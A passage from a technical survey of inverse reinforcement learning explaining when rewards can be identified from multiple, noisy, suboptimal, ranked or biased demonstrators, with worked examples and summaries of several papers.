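Demonstrators with the same reward, discount factor and temperature all produce the same frequencies in the same environment. Data from a thousand of them would make the table more accurate but would not narrow down *v*. This ambiguity matters when the environment changes. On the icy road, a learner that used the logarithms as rewards would keep trying to ride, although staying at home is better.

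Cao and colleagues showed the problem in a random MDP with ten states and five actions. They gave an algorithm the exact policy of a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.95 and ran it from six random starting points. The rewards it found reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the policy of a second demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.25, the algorithm recovered the reward up to a constant.

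An assumption about the reward can sometimes replace the second demonstrator. If the reader's reward is linear in being in the library and riding, how often she makes each choice determines both weights, whereas the perfect reader's behaviour left open whether she disliked cycling. The log-odds of choosing the library over home are 0.26 when she is at home and 2.26 when she is already at the library. The future benefit of the library is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from riding, which she must do to get there from home and avoids by staying there. Riding therefore has a weight of −1, half the difference in magnitude, and the formula then gives the library a weight of 2.

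Cao and colleagues also show when one demonstrator is enough, assuming that rewards depend only on the state. This assumption is testable. It would require the reader's two log-odds to be equal, and they are not, so her behaviour rules it out.

### The rank condition

Now suppose that two noisily rational people share a reward but have different environments or discount factors. The formula applies to each of them, with her own unknown value function. Setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives a linear equation for every state and action:

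*v*₁(*s*) − γ₁ Σ *T*₁(*s*′|*s*,*a*) *v*₁(*s*′) − *v*₂(*s*) + γ₂ Σ *T*₂(*s*′|*s*,*a*) *v*₂(*s*′) = λ log[π₂(*a*|*s*)/π₁(*a*|*s*)].

With |*S*| states there are 2|*S*| unknowns. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any demonstrator's behaviour. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix of this system has rank 2|*S*| − 1. The matrix contains only transition probabilities and discount factors, so a researcher who knows them can check the condition before observing any demonstrators.

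Cao and colleagues had already given an equivalent condition that is harder to check. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward.

If only the discount factors differ, the condition becomes simpler. The differences between one action's transition matrix and that of each other action, stacked into a single matrix, must have rank |*S*| − 1. The values of the discount factors don't matter, as long as they differ.

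With two states and the actions "stay" and "switch", the transition matrix for staying has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the one for switching has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The second row is −1 times the first, so the rank is 1, which equals |*S*| − 1. The reward is therefore identifiable up to a constant.

Suppose a second reader cares only about the current period, so her γ is 0. She rides from home to the library 27 per cent of the time and stays in the library 73 per cent of the time. Her log-odds in favour of the library are therefore −1 at home and 1 in the library, so her reward for riding is 1 lower than for staying in both places. The first reader's log-odds are 1.26 higher in both places. This difference is the discounted future benefit of being in the library, so the library is worth 2.53 more to her than home. Putting this difference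 in value into the formula gives all four rewards up to a constant.

If both actions have identical effects, the difference between their matrices is zero and has rank zero, so the reward is not identifiable. Suppose a shuttle moves the reader between home and library on a timetable, and she only decides whether to read or nap. Her choices reveal which activity she prefers in each place, but not which place she prefers, because she can't affect where she will be.

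Different transitions can also be enough when the discount factors are equal. For example, watching the reader on both the clear road and the icy road gives the required rank of 3.

But the learner may need a lot of data even when the rank is sufficient. In the stay-or-switch example, errors in the measured log-odds grow in inverse proportion to the gap between the two discount factors, so halving a small gap roughly quadruples the observations needed. Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can also make two identical environments look different enough to pass the rank test. Rolland and colleagues give a safer test based on the matrix's second smallest singular value, which measures how close the system is to losing rank. If every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, this value must exceed ε√(2|*A*|) times the larger discount factor, where |*A*| is the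 number of actions.

### Things that nobody can influence

Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes an exogenous variable, meaning one whose next value depends only on its current value, the reward cannot be identified from any number of demonstrators, even up to a constant. Weather, for example, affects people's choices but isn't affected by them.

To see why, add 5 to the reader's reward in every sunny period. Her expected total rises by the same amount whatever she does, so her behaviour stays the same. This is true for any discount factor and any pattern of weather, even if rain makes rides less likely to succeed. The learner can find out whether her preference for cycling over staying put is stronger in the sun than in the rain, but not whether she likes sunshine.

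The missing information matters only if someone can choose the weather, as in a new environment where the reader could take a train somewhere sunnier.

Rolland and colleagues turn this distinction into a general condition. Suppose the learner has watched demonstrators in two environments and picks any reward consistent with both. The learner is guaranteed an optimal policy in a third environment if and only if watching a demonstrator there would not narrow down the reward any further. Equivalently, adding the third environment to the system must raise the rank by exactly |*S*|, just enough to determine the third value function. When this holds, the remaining candidate rewards differ only by shaping in the third environment, so the learner can also compute the policy that is optimal without the entropy bonus.

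Observing two demonstrators who differ only in their discount factors is not always enough to predict how a third person with another discount factor would act. It is enough if at least one action commutes with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after another action leads to the same distribution over states. Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions where the actions do not commute and the prediction fails.

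### Tests in simulated environments

The algorithms of Rolland and colleagues take the demonstrators' policies as input, so their experiments test the algebra rather than how many observations a learner would need. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required, and the reward was identifiable up to a constant. The reward was also identifiable up to a constant in a gridworld with 100 squares, where one demonstrator's moves went to a random neighbouring square 40 per cent of the time and the other's 20 per cent of the time. The same held when the demonstrators differed only in their discount factors.

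They then added wind, which pushes the agent one extra step in a random direction. The wind is exogenous, and no number of demonstrators was enough to identify the reward. But after four demonstrators with different wind distributions, a fifth added no information, and the recovered reward produced an optimal policy under a new wind distribution. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that this number is linked to the number of wind directions, also four. A likely reason is that any distribution over four directions is a linear combination of four linearly independent ones.

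The paper's last environment is a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. It has 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, which gives 400 states. Two firms whose productivity had volatility parameters of 0.02 and 0.04 gave a rank of 552, well below the 799 required. Productivity is exogenous, but it accounts for only 20 of the 248 free dimensions, so most of the ambiguity has another source. Even so, the two firms were enough to predict a third with a volatility parameter of 0.6.

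The reward in this model is a combination of three quantities: output, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. When the learner knew these features, the rank rose to 803, the maximum possible, and the learner recovered the weights exactly, with no free constant. Adding more firms, however many, could not have achieved this without a correct assumption about the form of the reward.

### Unknown temperatures

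All these results assume that the learner knows the temperature λ. If λ is unknown but the same for every demonstrator, the learner can still recover the reward up to a positive scale and a constant, because behaviour depends only on the reward divided by λ.

Demonstrators may also have different temperatures, but this alone doesn't help identify the reward. Two demonstrators with different known temperatures but the same environment and discount factor leave the same shaping ambiguity in the reward as one demonstrator would. If their environments or discount factors also differ, a wrong assumption about their temperatures can distort the recovered reward.

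Sometimes the learner can detect the error. Suppose the second reader, who has γ = 0, really has a temperature of 2, but the learner assumes that it is 1. Her log-odds are now −0.5 and 0.5, so the learner concludes that a ride costs 0.5. Comparing her with the first reader, it finds a discounted future benefit of 0.76 from the choices at home and 1.76 from those in the library. These should be equal, and they are only if the second reader's temperature is twice the first's, so the learner can infer the ratio of their temperatures. This is possible because the two readers provide one more equation than the learner needs to identify the reward.

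Pooling people without recording who made which choice causes a subtler error. Suppose half of them have a temperature of 0.1 and half a temperature of 2, and everyone faces two decisions. A mistake loses 1 unit of reward in the first and 3 in the second. The pooled log-odds of choosing correctly are about 1.46 and 2.30, so a learner that assumed a single temperature would conclude that the second mistake was only 1.6 times as bad as the first. It would still identify the right action in each decision, but it would get the trade-off wrong if it had to risk one mistake to avoid the other. Recording who made each choice would solve this, with enough data on each person, because everyone's own log-odds have the correct ratio of three to one.

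A learner that can pay people can measure their temperatures directly. A one-off payment of 1 for taking an action raises that action's log-odds by 1/λ, so the learner can calculate someone's temperature λ from how much her behaviour changes.

### Learners that choose the tasks

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner controls incentives of this kind. The demonstrator is perfect, and in each task the learner chooses a reward to add to the demonstrator's own, which is unknown to the learner and the same in every task. This unknown reward lies between −1 and 1 in each state and is fixed at zero in one reference state.

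The learner builds an environment in which every state except the reference state offers two actions, staying there forever or moving permanently to the reference state. The demonstrator stays if the sum of the known and unknown rewards is positive and leaves if it is negative. Each demonstration therefore shows whether the unknown reward in each state is above or below a threshold the learner chose. The learner halves the remaining interval in all states at once with each demonstration, and so determines every reward to within 0.01 after seven demonstrations, regardless of the number of states.

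*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Amin and Singh, varies only the environment and adds no known rewards. According to Cao and colleagues, this approach identifies a state-only reward up to a constant and a positive scaling factor.

In the halving method, one wrong choice by a demonstrator permanently sends the learner into the wrong half of the interval. With noisily rational demonstrators, the learner would have to repeat each task and follow the majority, which takes many repetitions near the threshold, where choices are almost evenly split. It would do better to use the choice frequencies, because they also show how far the reward is from the threshold.

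If the learner can't choose the tasks, it may never identify the reward, but it can still limit how often it acts badly. In another algorithm from the 2017 paper, the learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Whenever its policy loses more than ε, the demonstrator shows the right behaviour and the learner cuts away about half of the ellipsoid. With *d* unknown weights, the learner makes at most 2*d*(*d* + 1) log(4√*d*/ε) such mistakes on any sequence of tasks, however long. For ten weights and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,065. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than order *d* log(1/ε) mistakes, so it may be possible to improve on this one by a factor of roughly *d*.

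### Deadlines and changing goals

A single demonstrator can sometimes provide the variation that otherwise comes from two. If she has a fixed deadline, she cares less about the future as the deadline approaches, so her policy changes. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which these changes identify a reward that stays the same over time, up to an additive constant, provided the learner knows the value of the final state.

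But the reader's goals may change over time. If her reward can differ in each of ten periods, the learner has 40 rewards to find, and 20 free numbers remain even when it knows her policy exactly. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) reduces this ambiguity by assuming that the reward has a simple structure.

One version assumes that the reward changes as rarely as possible. The algorithm works backwards from the deadline and finds the longest final stretch that a single constant reward can explain. It records a change at the start of that stretch, then repeats the search on the earlier periods. Shehab and colleagues prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes and takes polynomial time. Finding the sparsest solution to such a problem is generally hard, but it is tractable here because any reward that explains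 a stretch also explains every shorter stretch within it.

The other version assumes that the rewards at all times are combinations of the same few unknown features. If each column of a matrix lists the rewards at one time, the task is to find a consistent matrix of the lowest rank. That problem is hard to solve exactly, so Shehab and colleagues replace the rank with a convex approximation. They report that in several gridworlds their methods recovered rewards that were easier to interpret and transferred better than those of existing methods.

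Neither assumption guarantees that the inferred reward is the true one. Several constant rewards may explain the same stretch of behaviour, and a demonstrator's goals may change more often than the simplest explanation requires. More demonstrators with the same changing goals in the same environment could not reveal the error, because the simplest explanation already fits their behaviour exactly.

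## Demonstrators whose shortfall is bounded or ranked

The models so far describe how demonstrators err, but sometimes a learner knows only how far they fall short of optimal performance. For example, a driving school may know that its graduates take at most 10 per cent longer than a professional on any route, but not which mistakes slow them down. Such a limit is less informative than a noise distribution, but it restricts which reward functions are possible without any assumption about why people err.

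A declared limit ε on a demonstrator's suboptimality gap means that no other policy beats hers by more than ε. Let the occupancy *d* of a policy be the share of its discounted time that it spends on each state-action pair. Measured per unit of discounted time, its value under the reward *r* is the dot product *r*·*d*, so the limit says that

*r*·*d*′ − *r*·*d* ≤ ε for every policy *d*′.

For any given *d*′, this is a linear inequality in the rewards. Each demonstrator contributes such inequalities, and the feasible reward set contains the rewards that satisfy all of them. Adding a demonstrator therefore either shrinks the feasible set or leaves it unchanged.

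### Weaker experts alongside an optimal one

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that observes an optimal expert and several weaker ones. The learner knows an upper limit on each weaker expert's loss from any starting state.

The reader who chooses between home and library can serve as the optimal expert. As before, her behaviour implies that *h*′ + *l* ≥ 2*h*, where *h*, *h*′ and *l* are the rewards for staying at home, riding from home and staying in the library. Now add a second reader who never rides. If she starts at home, she loses 1 under the true rewards, and suppose the learner knows that she loses at most 1. This gives a new inequality:

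*h*′ + *l* − 2*h* ≤ 1.

It rules out the true rewards multiplied by ten, under which she would lose 10, but a reward of zero everywhere and shaped versions of the true rewards still fit. The inequality also adds no information about the reward for riding home, which neither reader ever does.

Poiani and colleagues derive the general form of this restriction (Theorem 3). An action is a mistake if the optimal expert never chooses it, and ζ is the loss from taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. For each weaker expert, the sum of ζ over all her mistakes, weighted by how often she makes them in discounted time, can't exceed her declared limit. The second reader stays at home in every period, which adds up to 2 discounted periods, so each of these mistakes loses at most 1/2. If she stayed at home only half the time and declared the same limit, the learner could conclude only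 that each mistake loses at most 3/2.

Weaker experts are therefore most informative when they act very differently from the optimal expert and still lose little. They add nothing if they act exactly as she does. They also add nothing if their declared limits are at least 1/(1 − γ), because no policy can lose more than that when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller set takes at least as many samples as estimating the set for the optimal expert alone. When the limits are tight, the number of samples also has to grow at least in inverse proportion to the smallest probability with which a weaker expert takes any of her actions. If all the limits are below that probability, sampling every state and action equally often is close to the best possible method.

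### No optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues do not assume an optimal expert. They consider several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on her gap. Dividing every reward by a thousand would also divide every gap by a thousand, so they fix the scale by requiring rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs.

Consider one state with three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*. The true reward is 1 for *a* and 0 for the others. One demonstrator takes *a* and *b* equally often, so her true gap is 1/2, and she declares 1/2. The reward *r* is then feasible if

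max(*r*ₐ, *r*_b, *r*_c) − (*r*ₐ + *r*_b)/2 ≤ 1/2.

Because the rewards add up to 1, this is equivalent to *r*_c ≤ 2/3. The learner now knows that *c* can't have all the reward, but *b* still could, and in that case always taking *a* would lose 1.

A second demonstrator takes *a* and *c* equally often and also declares a limit of 1/2. By symmetry, her limit implies *r*_b ≤ 2/3. The worst case for *a* is now a reward of 2/3 for *b*, 1/3 for *c* and 0 for *a*. The second demonstrator therefore lowers the worst gap of *a* from 1 to 2/3. The gap stays above 0 even though *a* is the only action that both demonstrators take.

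Suppose earlier demonstrators visited *Z* distinct state-action pairs, and a new demonstrator spends a share α of her time on other pairs. By Theorem 3.5 of Kim and colleagues, she is certain to shrink the set if her declared limit is below α/*Z*. The set shrinks because it loses the reward that equals 1/*Z* on each of those *Z* pairs and zero elsewhere. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under this reward, but the new one falls short by α/*Z*, which exceeds her limit.

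The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example, the second demonstrator shrinks the set even though α/*Z* is 1/4, which is below her limit of 1/2. An exact test in the paper's appendix compares her limit with the largest gap she could have under any reward that is still feasible. That gap is 1, for a reward placed entirely on *b*. It exceeds her limit, so the test correctly shows that she shrinks the set.

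The declared limits have to be true. If both demonstrators declare 0.3, the learner excludes the true reward, since their real gaps are 1/2. The learner cannot detect the error, because a constant reward satisfies every limit and the feasible set is therefore never empty. The worst gap of *a* over the set also falls to 0.53, so the learner appears better informed than it did with the true limits.

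When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous values and lowering them gradually while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. A constant reward satisfies all the constraints, so the choice of limits has to depend mostly on validation performance, and measuring that requires some independent evidence about the true goal.

### What limits the worst gap

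Theorem 3.6 of Kim and colleagues gives an upper bound on the worst gap of the optimal policy. For any choice of weights, the worst gap is at most the weighted average of the demonstrators' limits plus the distance between the weighted average of their occupancies and the optimal occupancy. Both averages use the same weights, and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences.

In the example, every such average takes action *a* half the time, so the distance is 1 and the bound is 1.5, although no gap can exceed 1. The distance can be halved because both occupancies add up to 1, so any time missing from one action appears on another. The bound is then 1, which is still uninformative. The theorem is more useful for better demonstrators. If a demonstrator takes *a* 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, and declares a shortfall of 0.2, the bound is 0.6, or 0.4 with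 the halved distance. The actual worst gap is 0.25.

Kim and colleagues present Theorem 3.7 as the more surprising result, because it is supposed to need only enough coverage and no near-optimal demonstrator. It concerns rewards under which the optimal policy would have a gap above δ. For each of these false rewards, there has to be a reference reward that makes the optimal policy optimal, and a demonstrator who meets two conditions:

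- Under the reference reward, her gap is within δ of the limit she declared.
- The optimal policy's lead over her is larger under the false reward than under the reference reward.

Her gap under the false reward then exceeds her limit, which rules out that reward. If every false reward can be ruled out this way, the worst gap is at most δ.

But no demonstrator can meet these conditions for a reward given only for an action the optimal policy never takes. The optimal policy earns nothing under such a reward, so it can't outperform any demonstrator, whereas under the reference reward it does at least as well as every demonstrator. In a problem with one state and one best action, a reward of this kind always gives the optimal policy a gap of 1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing in such a problem for any δ below 1, including the 2/3 in the example.

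The worst gap can't fall below the smallest declared limit, so no proof can guarantee a smaller gap. Suppose the smallest limit is ε, and consider a reward that makes *b* better than the other two actions by exactly ε. No policy loses more than ε under this reward, so every demonstrator satisfies her limit and the reward stays feasible. Always taking *a* loses ε. The same argument works in larger MDPs, provided some policy can spend at least a share ε of its time on a single state-action pair that the optimal policy never visits. In such MDPs, the learner needs at least one demonstrator with a small declared limit to reach a small worst gap.

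More demonstrators of the same quality may not help. In the example, the policy of anyone who takes *a* at most half the time is a mixture of the policies of the first two demonstrators and of people who never take *a*. If that person declares their true gap, the constraint it adds already follows from the constraints of the others. The worst gap stays at 2/3 even with a million such people, while the single demonstrator who takes *a* 80 per cent of the time would reduce it to 0.25.

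### Comparison with likelihood and ranking methods

Kim and colleagues also prove that two established approaches can have a constant error even when the bound in Theorem 3.6 is arbitrarily small (Proposition 3.9). One is maximum entropy IRL with each demonstrator's temperature set only by her declared gap. The other fits a reward to rankings of the demonstrators.

The example for maximum entropy IRL has two actions. A good demonstrator takes the better one, say, 90 per cent of the time and declares a bound of 0.1. The others always take the worse one and declare a bound of 1, which is true but uninformative. They don't constrain the feasible set, so the worst gap stays at 0.11 however many there are. Maximum entropy IRL, however, uses their choices as evidence about the reward. If everyone has the same temperature, one bad demonstrator is enough to make the worse action look better. If the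 good demonstrator's temperature is a tenth of the others', nine bad demonstrators are needed.

This failure depends on treating people who may be arbitrarily bad as if they tended to choose well. The proof fixes the temperatures in advance, so it doesn't cover methods that estimate each person's skill from the data. Maximum entropy also doesn't always do worse. In the example with three actions, the two demonstrators together take action *a* half the time and each of the other actions a quarter of the time, so maximum entropy correctly gives *a* the highest reward.

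The example against ranking methods is less convincing. It has three actions and includes a demonstrator who always takes the best one and declares a gap of zero, so the feasible set contains the answer from the start. Two mediocre demonstrators almost always take the middle action, and a bad one always takes the worst. The learner is given the comparisons that rank the optimal and mediocre demonstrators above the bad one, but not the two that rank the optimal demonstrator above the mediocre ones, and it gives all the reward to the middle action. If the two missing comparisons are added, the same method gives all the reward to the best action.

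### Tests with portals and arithmetic tools

The first experiment by Kim and colleagues uses a 20 by 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that move the agent elsewhere. A demonstrator uses the portals she knows about correctly and otherwise walks as if there were none. In one case, each new demonstrator knows one more portal than the last, so the twentieth is optimal. In the other, each knows a single, different portal. The learner saw 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator, and the results are averages over 20 random maps:

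| Knowledge | Demonstrators | Gap with feasible set | Gap with maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Growing | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| One portal each | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

With one demonstrator, the two cases are the same task, so the difference between 0.428 and 0.389 gives an idea of how much results vary by chance. The improvement from 1 to 20 demonstrators is far larger.

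The gap in the table measures how much the truly optimal policy loses under the learned reward, rather than how much a learner following the learned reward would lose under the true one. Even a constant reward would score zero on this measure. Kim and colleagues also set every declared limit to 0.1, regardless of how many portals a demonstrator knew. With these limits, some feasible reward still gives the optimal policy a gap of about 0.1, so the much lower figures in the table depend on the rule that selects one reward from the feasible set, as well as on how far the set has shrunk.

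That rule takes a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse than the demonstrators, and picks the feasible reward under which the average demonstrator outperforms the baseline by the largest margin. It excludes constant rewards unless every feasible reward gives the average demonstrator and the baseline the same value.

In the second experiment, a small language model learned to score answers to arithmetic questions. A correct answer is a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The model scored a correct answer above an answer with a single wrong tool 63.7 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent that Kim and colleagues give for a constant reward.

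The design favours their method because the baseline answers replaced every tool with the word "unknown". Wherever a demonstrator made a mistake, the baseline made the same one, so subtracting the baseline cancelled it. People's mistakes would rarely match a baseline's so closely.

### What a ranking adds

A learner may not know how much anyone loses but still know who does better than whom. Rankings can reveal things that an optimal expert's behaviour hides. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, give a simple case. An expert chooses the best of three routes and never takes the other two. One of these may be far worse than the other, but a reward that treats them as equal explains her behaviour perfectly. (Castro wrote the paper in 2011, when a conference rejected it, and posted it eight years later almost unchanged.)

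Rankings can also identify the best action when no demonstrator performs well. In the example with three actions, suppose a third demonstrator takes *b* and *c* equally often and never takes *a*, and the learner is told only that she does worse than each of the other two. She differs from the first demonstrator only in taking *c* instead of *a*, and from the second only in taking *b* instead of *a*, so *r*ₐ > *r*_c and *r*ₐ > *r*_b. The best action is therefore *a*, although the declared limits left a worst gap of 2/3 and no demonstrator takes *a* more than half the time.

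Kim and colleagues show how to add such comparisons to the feasible set as linear constraints, which can include the size of the difference if the learner knows it. In this example, each of the two better demonstrators earns 1/2 more than the third. A learner that knows this can add the constraints *r*ₐ − *r*_b ≥ 1 and *r*ₐ − *r*_c ≥ 1, and only the true reward satisfies both.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, applied rankings to much larger problems. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network to assign a reward to each state, so that better-ranked trajectories get higher total rewards. If two trajectories have total rewards *R*₁ and *R*₂, the model predicts that the second ranks higher with probability e^(*R*₂)/(e^(*R*₁) + e^(*R*₂)), and training makes the observed rankings as likely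 as possible. A constant reward can't explain why one trajectory ranks above another of the same length, because both would have the same total. T-REX then trains a policy on the learned reward.

For each of eight Atari games, T-REX learned from 12 demonstrations ranked by their true scores. The demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning agent at different stages of training. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the games. In Breakout, it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. With demonstrations by human novices, it beat the best human in three of five games.

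T-REX can learn from an imperfect ranking. In a simulated task with a hopping robot, it tolerated errors in up to about 15 per cent of the pairs. Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations. The workers labelled 63 to 88 per cent of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

Extrapolation works only if whatever distinguishes good demonstrations from bad ones also distinguishes excellent behaviour from good behaviour. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games, and the policy learned to prolong them without clearly winning or losing. In Hero, T-REX scored 0 while the best demonstration scored 13,235. It also did worse than the best demonstration in one test with a simulated four-legged robot, where the learned reward was only weakly related to the true one.

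More rankings can't determine the value of something that none of the demonstrations contain. If the example had a fourth action that nobody took, no comparison among the three demonstrators would involve it. A neural network would still assign it a reward, based on its resemblance to the other actions.

Rankings also require that some demonstrators do better than others overall. The first two demonstrators in the example are equally good in different ways, so a strict ranking can't place one above the other, but their declared limits are still informative.

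### Choosing a policy while the reward stays ambiguous

A learner usually has to act while more than one reward still fits the data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most methods optimise one of these feasible rewards without estimating the loss if a different one is true. They propose choosing the option whose largest possible loss over the feasible rewards is smallest. This worst-case loss also measures how uninformative the data are for the task. If it is too high, the learner needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

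Applied to the three actions, the rule gives these policies:

| What the learner knows | Shares of *a*, *b*, *c* | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 |
| First demonstrator's limit | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.50 |
| Both limits | 5/9, 2/9, 2/9 | 0.44 |
| Both limits and the ranking | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

With one demonstrator, the safest policy is to copy her. With two who each lose 1/2, the learner can guarantee a loss slightly below 1/2. In general, the guaranteed loss is at most the smallest declared limit, since the learner can copy the demonstrator who declared it.

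With both limits but no ranking, the robust policy loses 0.44 under the true reward, whereas always taking *a* would lose nothing. A learner that considered all feasible rewards equally likely would take *a*, whose average reward over the set is 0.40, compared with 0.30 for each of the others. But nothing in the demonstrations suggests that the feasible rewards are equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because their learner knows only that the true reward is somewhere in the set.

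The selection rule of Kim and colleagues also leads to *a* here, if the baseline takes all three actions equally often. But it can fail, because it averages the demonstrators without using their declared gaps. Suppose a third demonstrator joins the first two, takes *b* 80 per cent of the time and *a* otherwise, and honestly declares a gap of 0.8. Her limit excludes nothing, so the feasible set and the robust policy stay the same. However, the average demonstrator now takes *b* slightly more often than *a*, so the rule selects a reward of 2/3 for *b* and 1/3 for *a*. A learner that optimises this reward always takes *b* and earns nothing.

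The robust choice is hard to compute in large problems. For a given policy, the largest loss occurs at a corner of the feasible set. The set for both limits has only five corners, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Lazzati and Metelli note that the difficulty depends on the task. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves the easier task of estimating how much better one given policy is than another, using demonstrators with bounded gaps and comparisons between trajectories or policies. Its guarantee requires some reward that strictly satisfies every constraint, so it doesn't cover a demonstrator whose declared gap is exactly zero.

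In a small simulated test with six pieces of feedback, the difference between two policies could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02 under the feasible rewards. Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an answer based on an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by up to 1.64. The true difference was 0.39. Because the range includes zero, the feedback was not enough to determine which policy was better, and optimising a single feasible reward would not have revealed this.

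## Demonstrators with unknown systematic biases

In every case so far, the learner had some information about how its demonstrators err, even if only a limit on their losses or a ranking. But people also make systematic mistakes that nobody has described in advance. Someone may repeat the same error every day because they don't plan far enough ahead or have a false belief about where a road leads. The learner then has to infer both what that person wants and how they err from their behaviour alone.

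### One policy and many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, describe a person by a reward *R* and a planner *p*, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner therefore contains all her biases as well as her competence. The learner sees only the policy *p*(*R*), and any pair that produces the same policy explains her behaviour equally well.

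Suppose the reader has her usual rewards of 2 for each period that begins in the library and −1 for each ride, and her goal discounts them at γ = 1/2. But she is short-sighted and plans as if γ were 1/4. From home, riding over and staying seems to be worth −1 + 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = −1/3, so she stays at home, although the trip is really worth 1. If she starts in the library, she stays there too. Here are five explanations of this policy, with the true value, starting from home, of what a learner would do if it believed each one:

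| How she plans | Her reward | Best policy for that reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sightedly | 2 for the library, −1 for riding | Ride over and stay | 1 |
| Rationally | 1 for staying put, 0 for riding | Stay at home | 0 |
| Anti-rationally, always choosing the worst policy | −1 for staying put, 0 for riding | Ride back and forth | −2/3 |
| Indifferently, staying put whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Any | −2/3 to 1 |
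| Short-sightedly, but against her own reward | −2 for the library, 1 for riding | Ride back and forth | −2/3 |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove (Theorem 4.1) that for every policy and every reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward.

They also bound the loss (Theorem 4.2). They consider the reward under which the best and worst policies differ most, by an amount *D*. Negating this reward makes the worst policy the best, so any policy's losses under the two rewards add up to *D*. One of the losses is therefore at least *D*/2, by the earlier argument about two worlds with the same data. In the reader's problem, with rewards between −1 and 1, *D* is 4, so every policy loses at least 2 under some reward that fits her behaviour. A learner that picks one reward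 and optimises it may lose all 4, since the negated reward fits too.

Observing a noisily rational person in more environments narrows down their reward, but it doesn't help when a person's biases are unknown. Someone whose reward is the negative of the reader's, and who plans to minimize it, would act exactly as the reader does on the icy road and in every other environment.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has likewise argued that the problem stays hard with unlimited data. A learner that could perfectly predict what a person would do in every situation could act as well as she does. To act better, it would need a model of her mistakes, and better predictions don't supply one. All five rows of the table already predict the reader's behaviour perfectly.

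### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a later version of the same work, Mindermann and Armstrong argue that when several explanations fit equally well, the usual preference for the simplest does not select the right one. They measure how complex a planner and reward are by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both.

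Any program that outputs a planner and a reward that fit the person's behavior needs only a short addition to output the policy, because it can apply the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn the policy into the rational explanation, by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the person does, or into the indifferent or anti-rational explanation. These three are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest possible explanation (Proposition 7). Negating both the planner and the reward also takes only a short addition, so the true explanation and its negation have similar lengths (Proposition 8).

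Despite these two results, a preference for simplicity could still pick the true explanation. "Slightly longer" means longer by at most some constant, and that constant can be large enough to matter. A common version of Occam's razor halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so if the true explanation were 30 bits shorter than each of its rivals, it would be about a billion times more likely than any of them.

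The argument also depends on the true explanation being much longer than the three simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong present this as a conjecture and support it with evidence about people. In one experiment, the irrelevant last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of a person would have to include the size of every such effect in every situation. It would also have to settle what counts as irrational, which people judge differently depending on their culture and even on the order of the questions. None of this information is in the policy. Mindermann and Armstrong don't try to prove the conjecture, because formally defining a reasonable explanation would probably already solve the problem.

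The length of a program also depends on the programming language. In a language where the symbol 0 stands for the true planner and reward, the true explanation is the shortest possible, but designing that language requires already knowing the answer. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by requiring that the additions described above be short. They admit that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open question. Even among ordinary languages, one with a command for finding a maximum but none for finding a minimum would make the rational explanation shorter than the anti-rational one, and the reverse would hold if it had only the minimum command. The sign of the inferred reward could then depend on which command the language includes.

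### What a crowd adds

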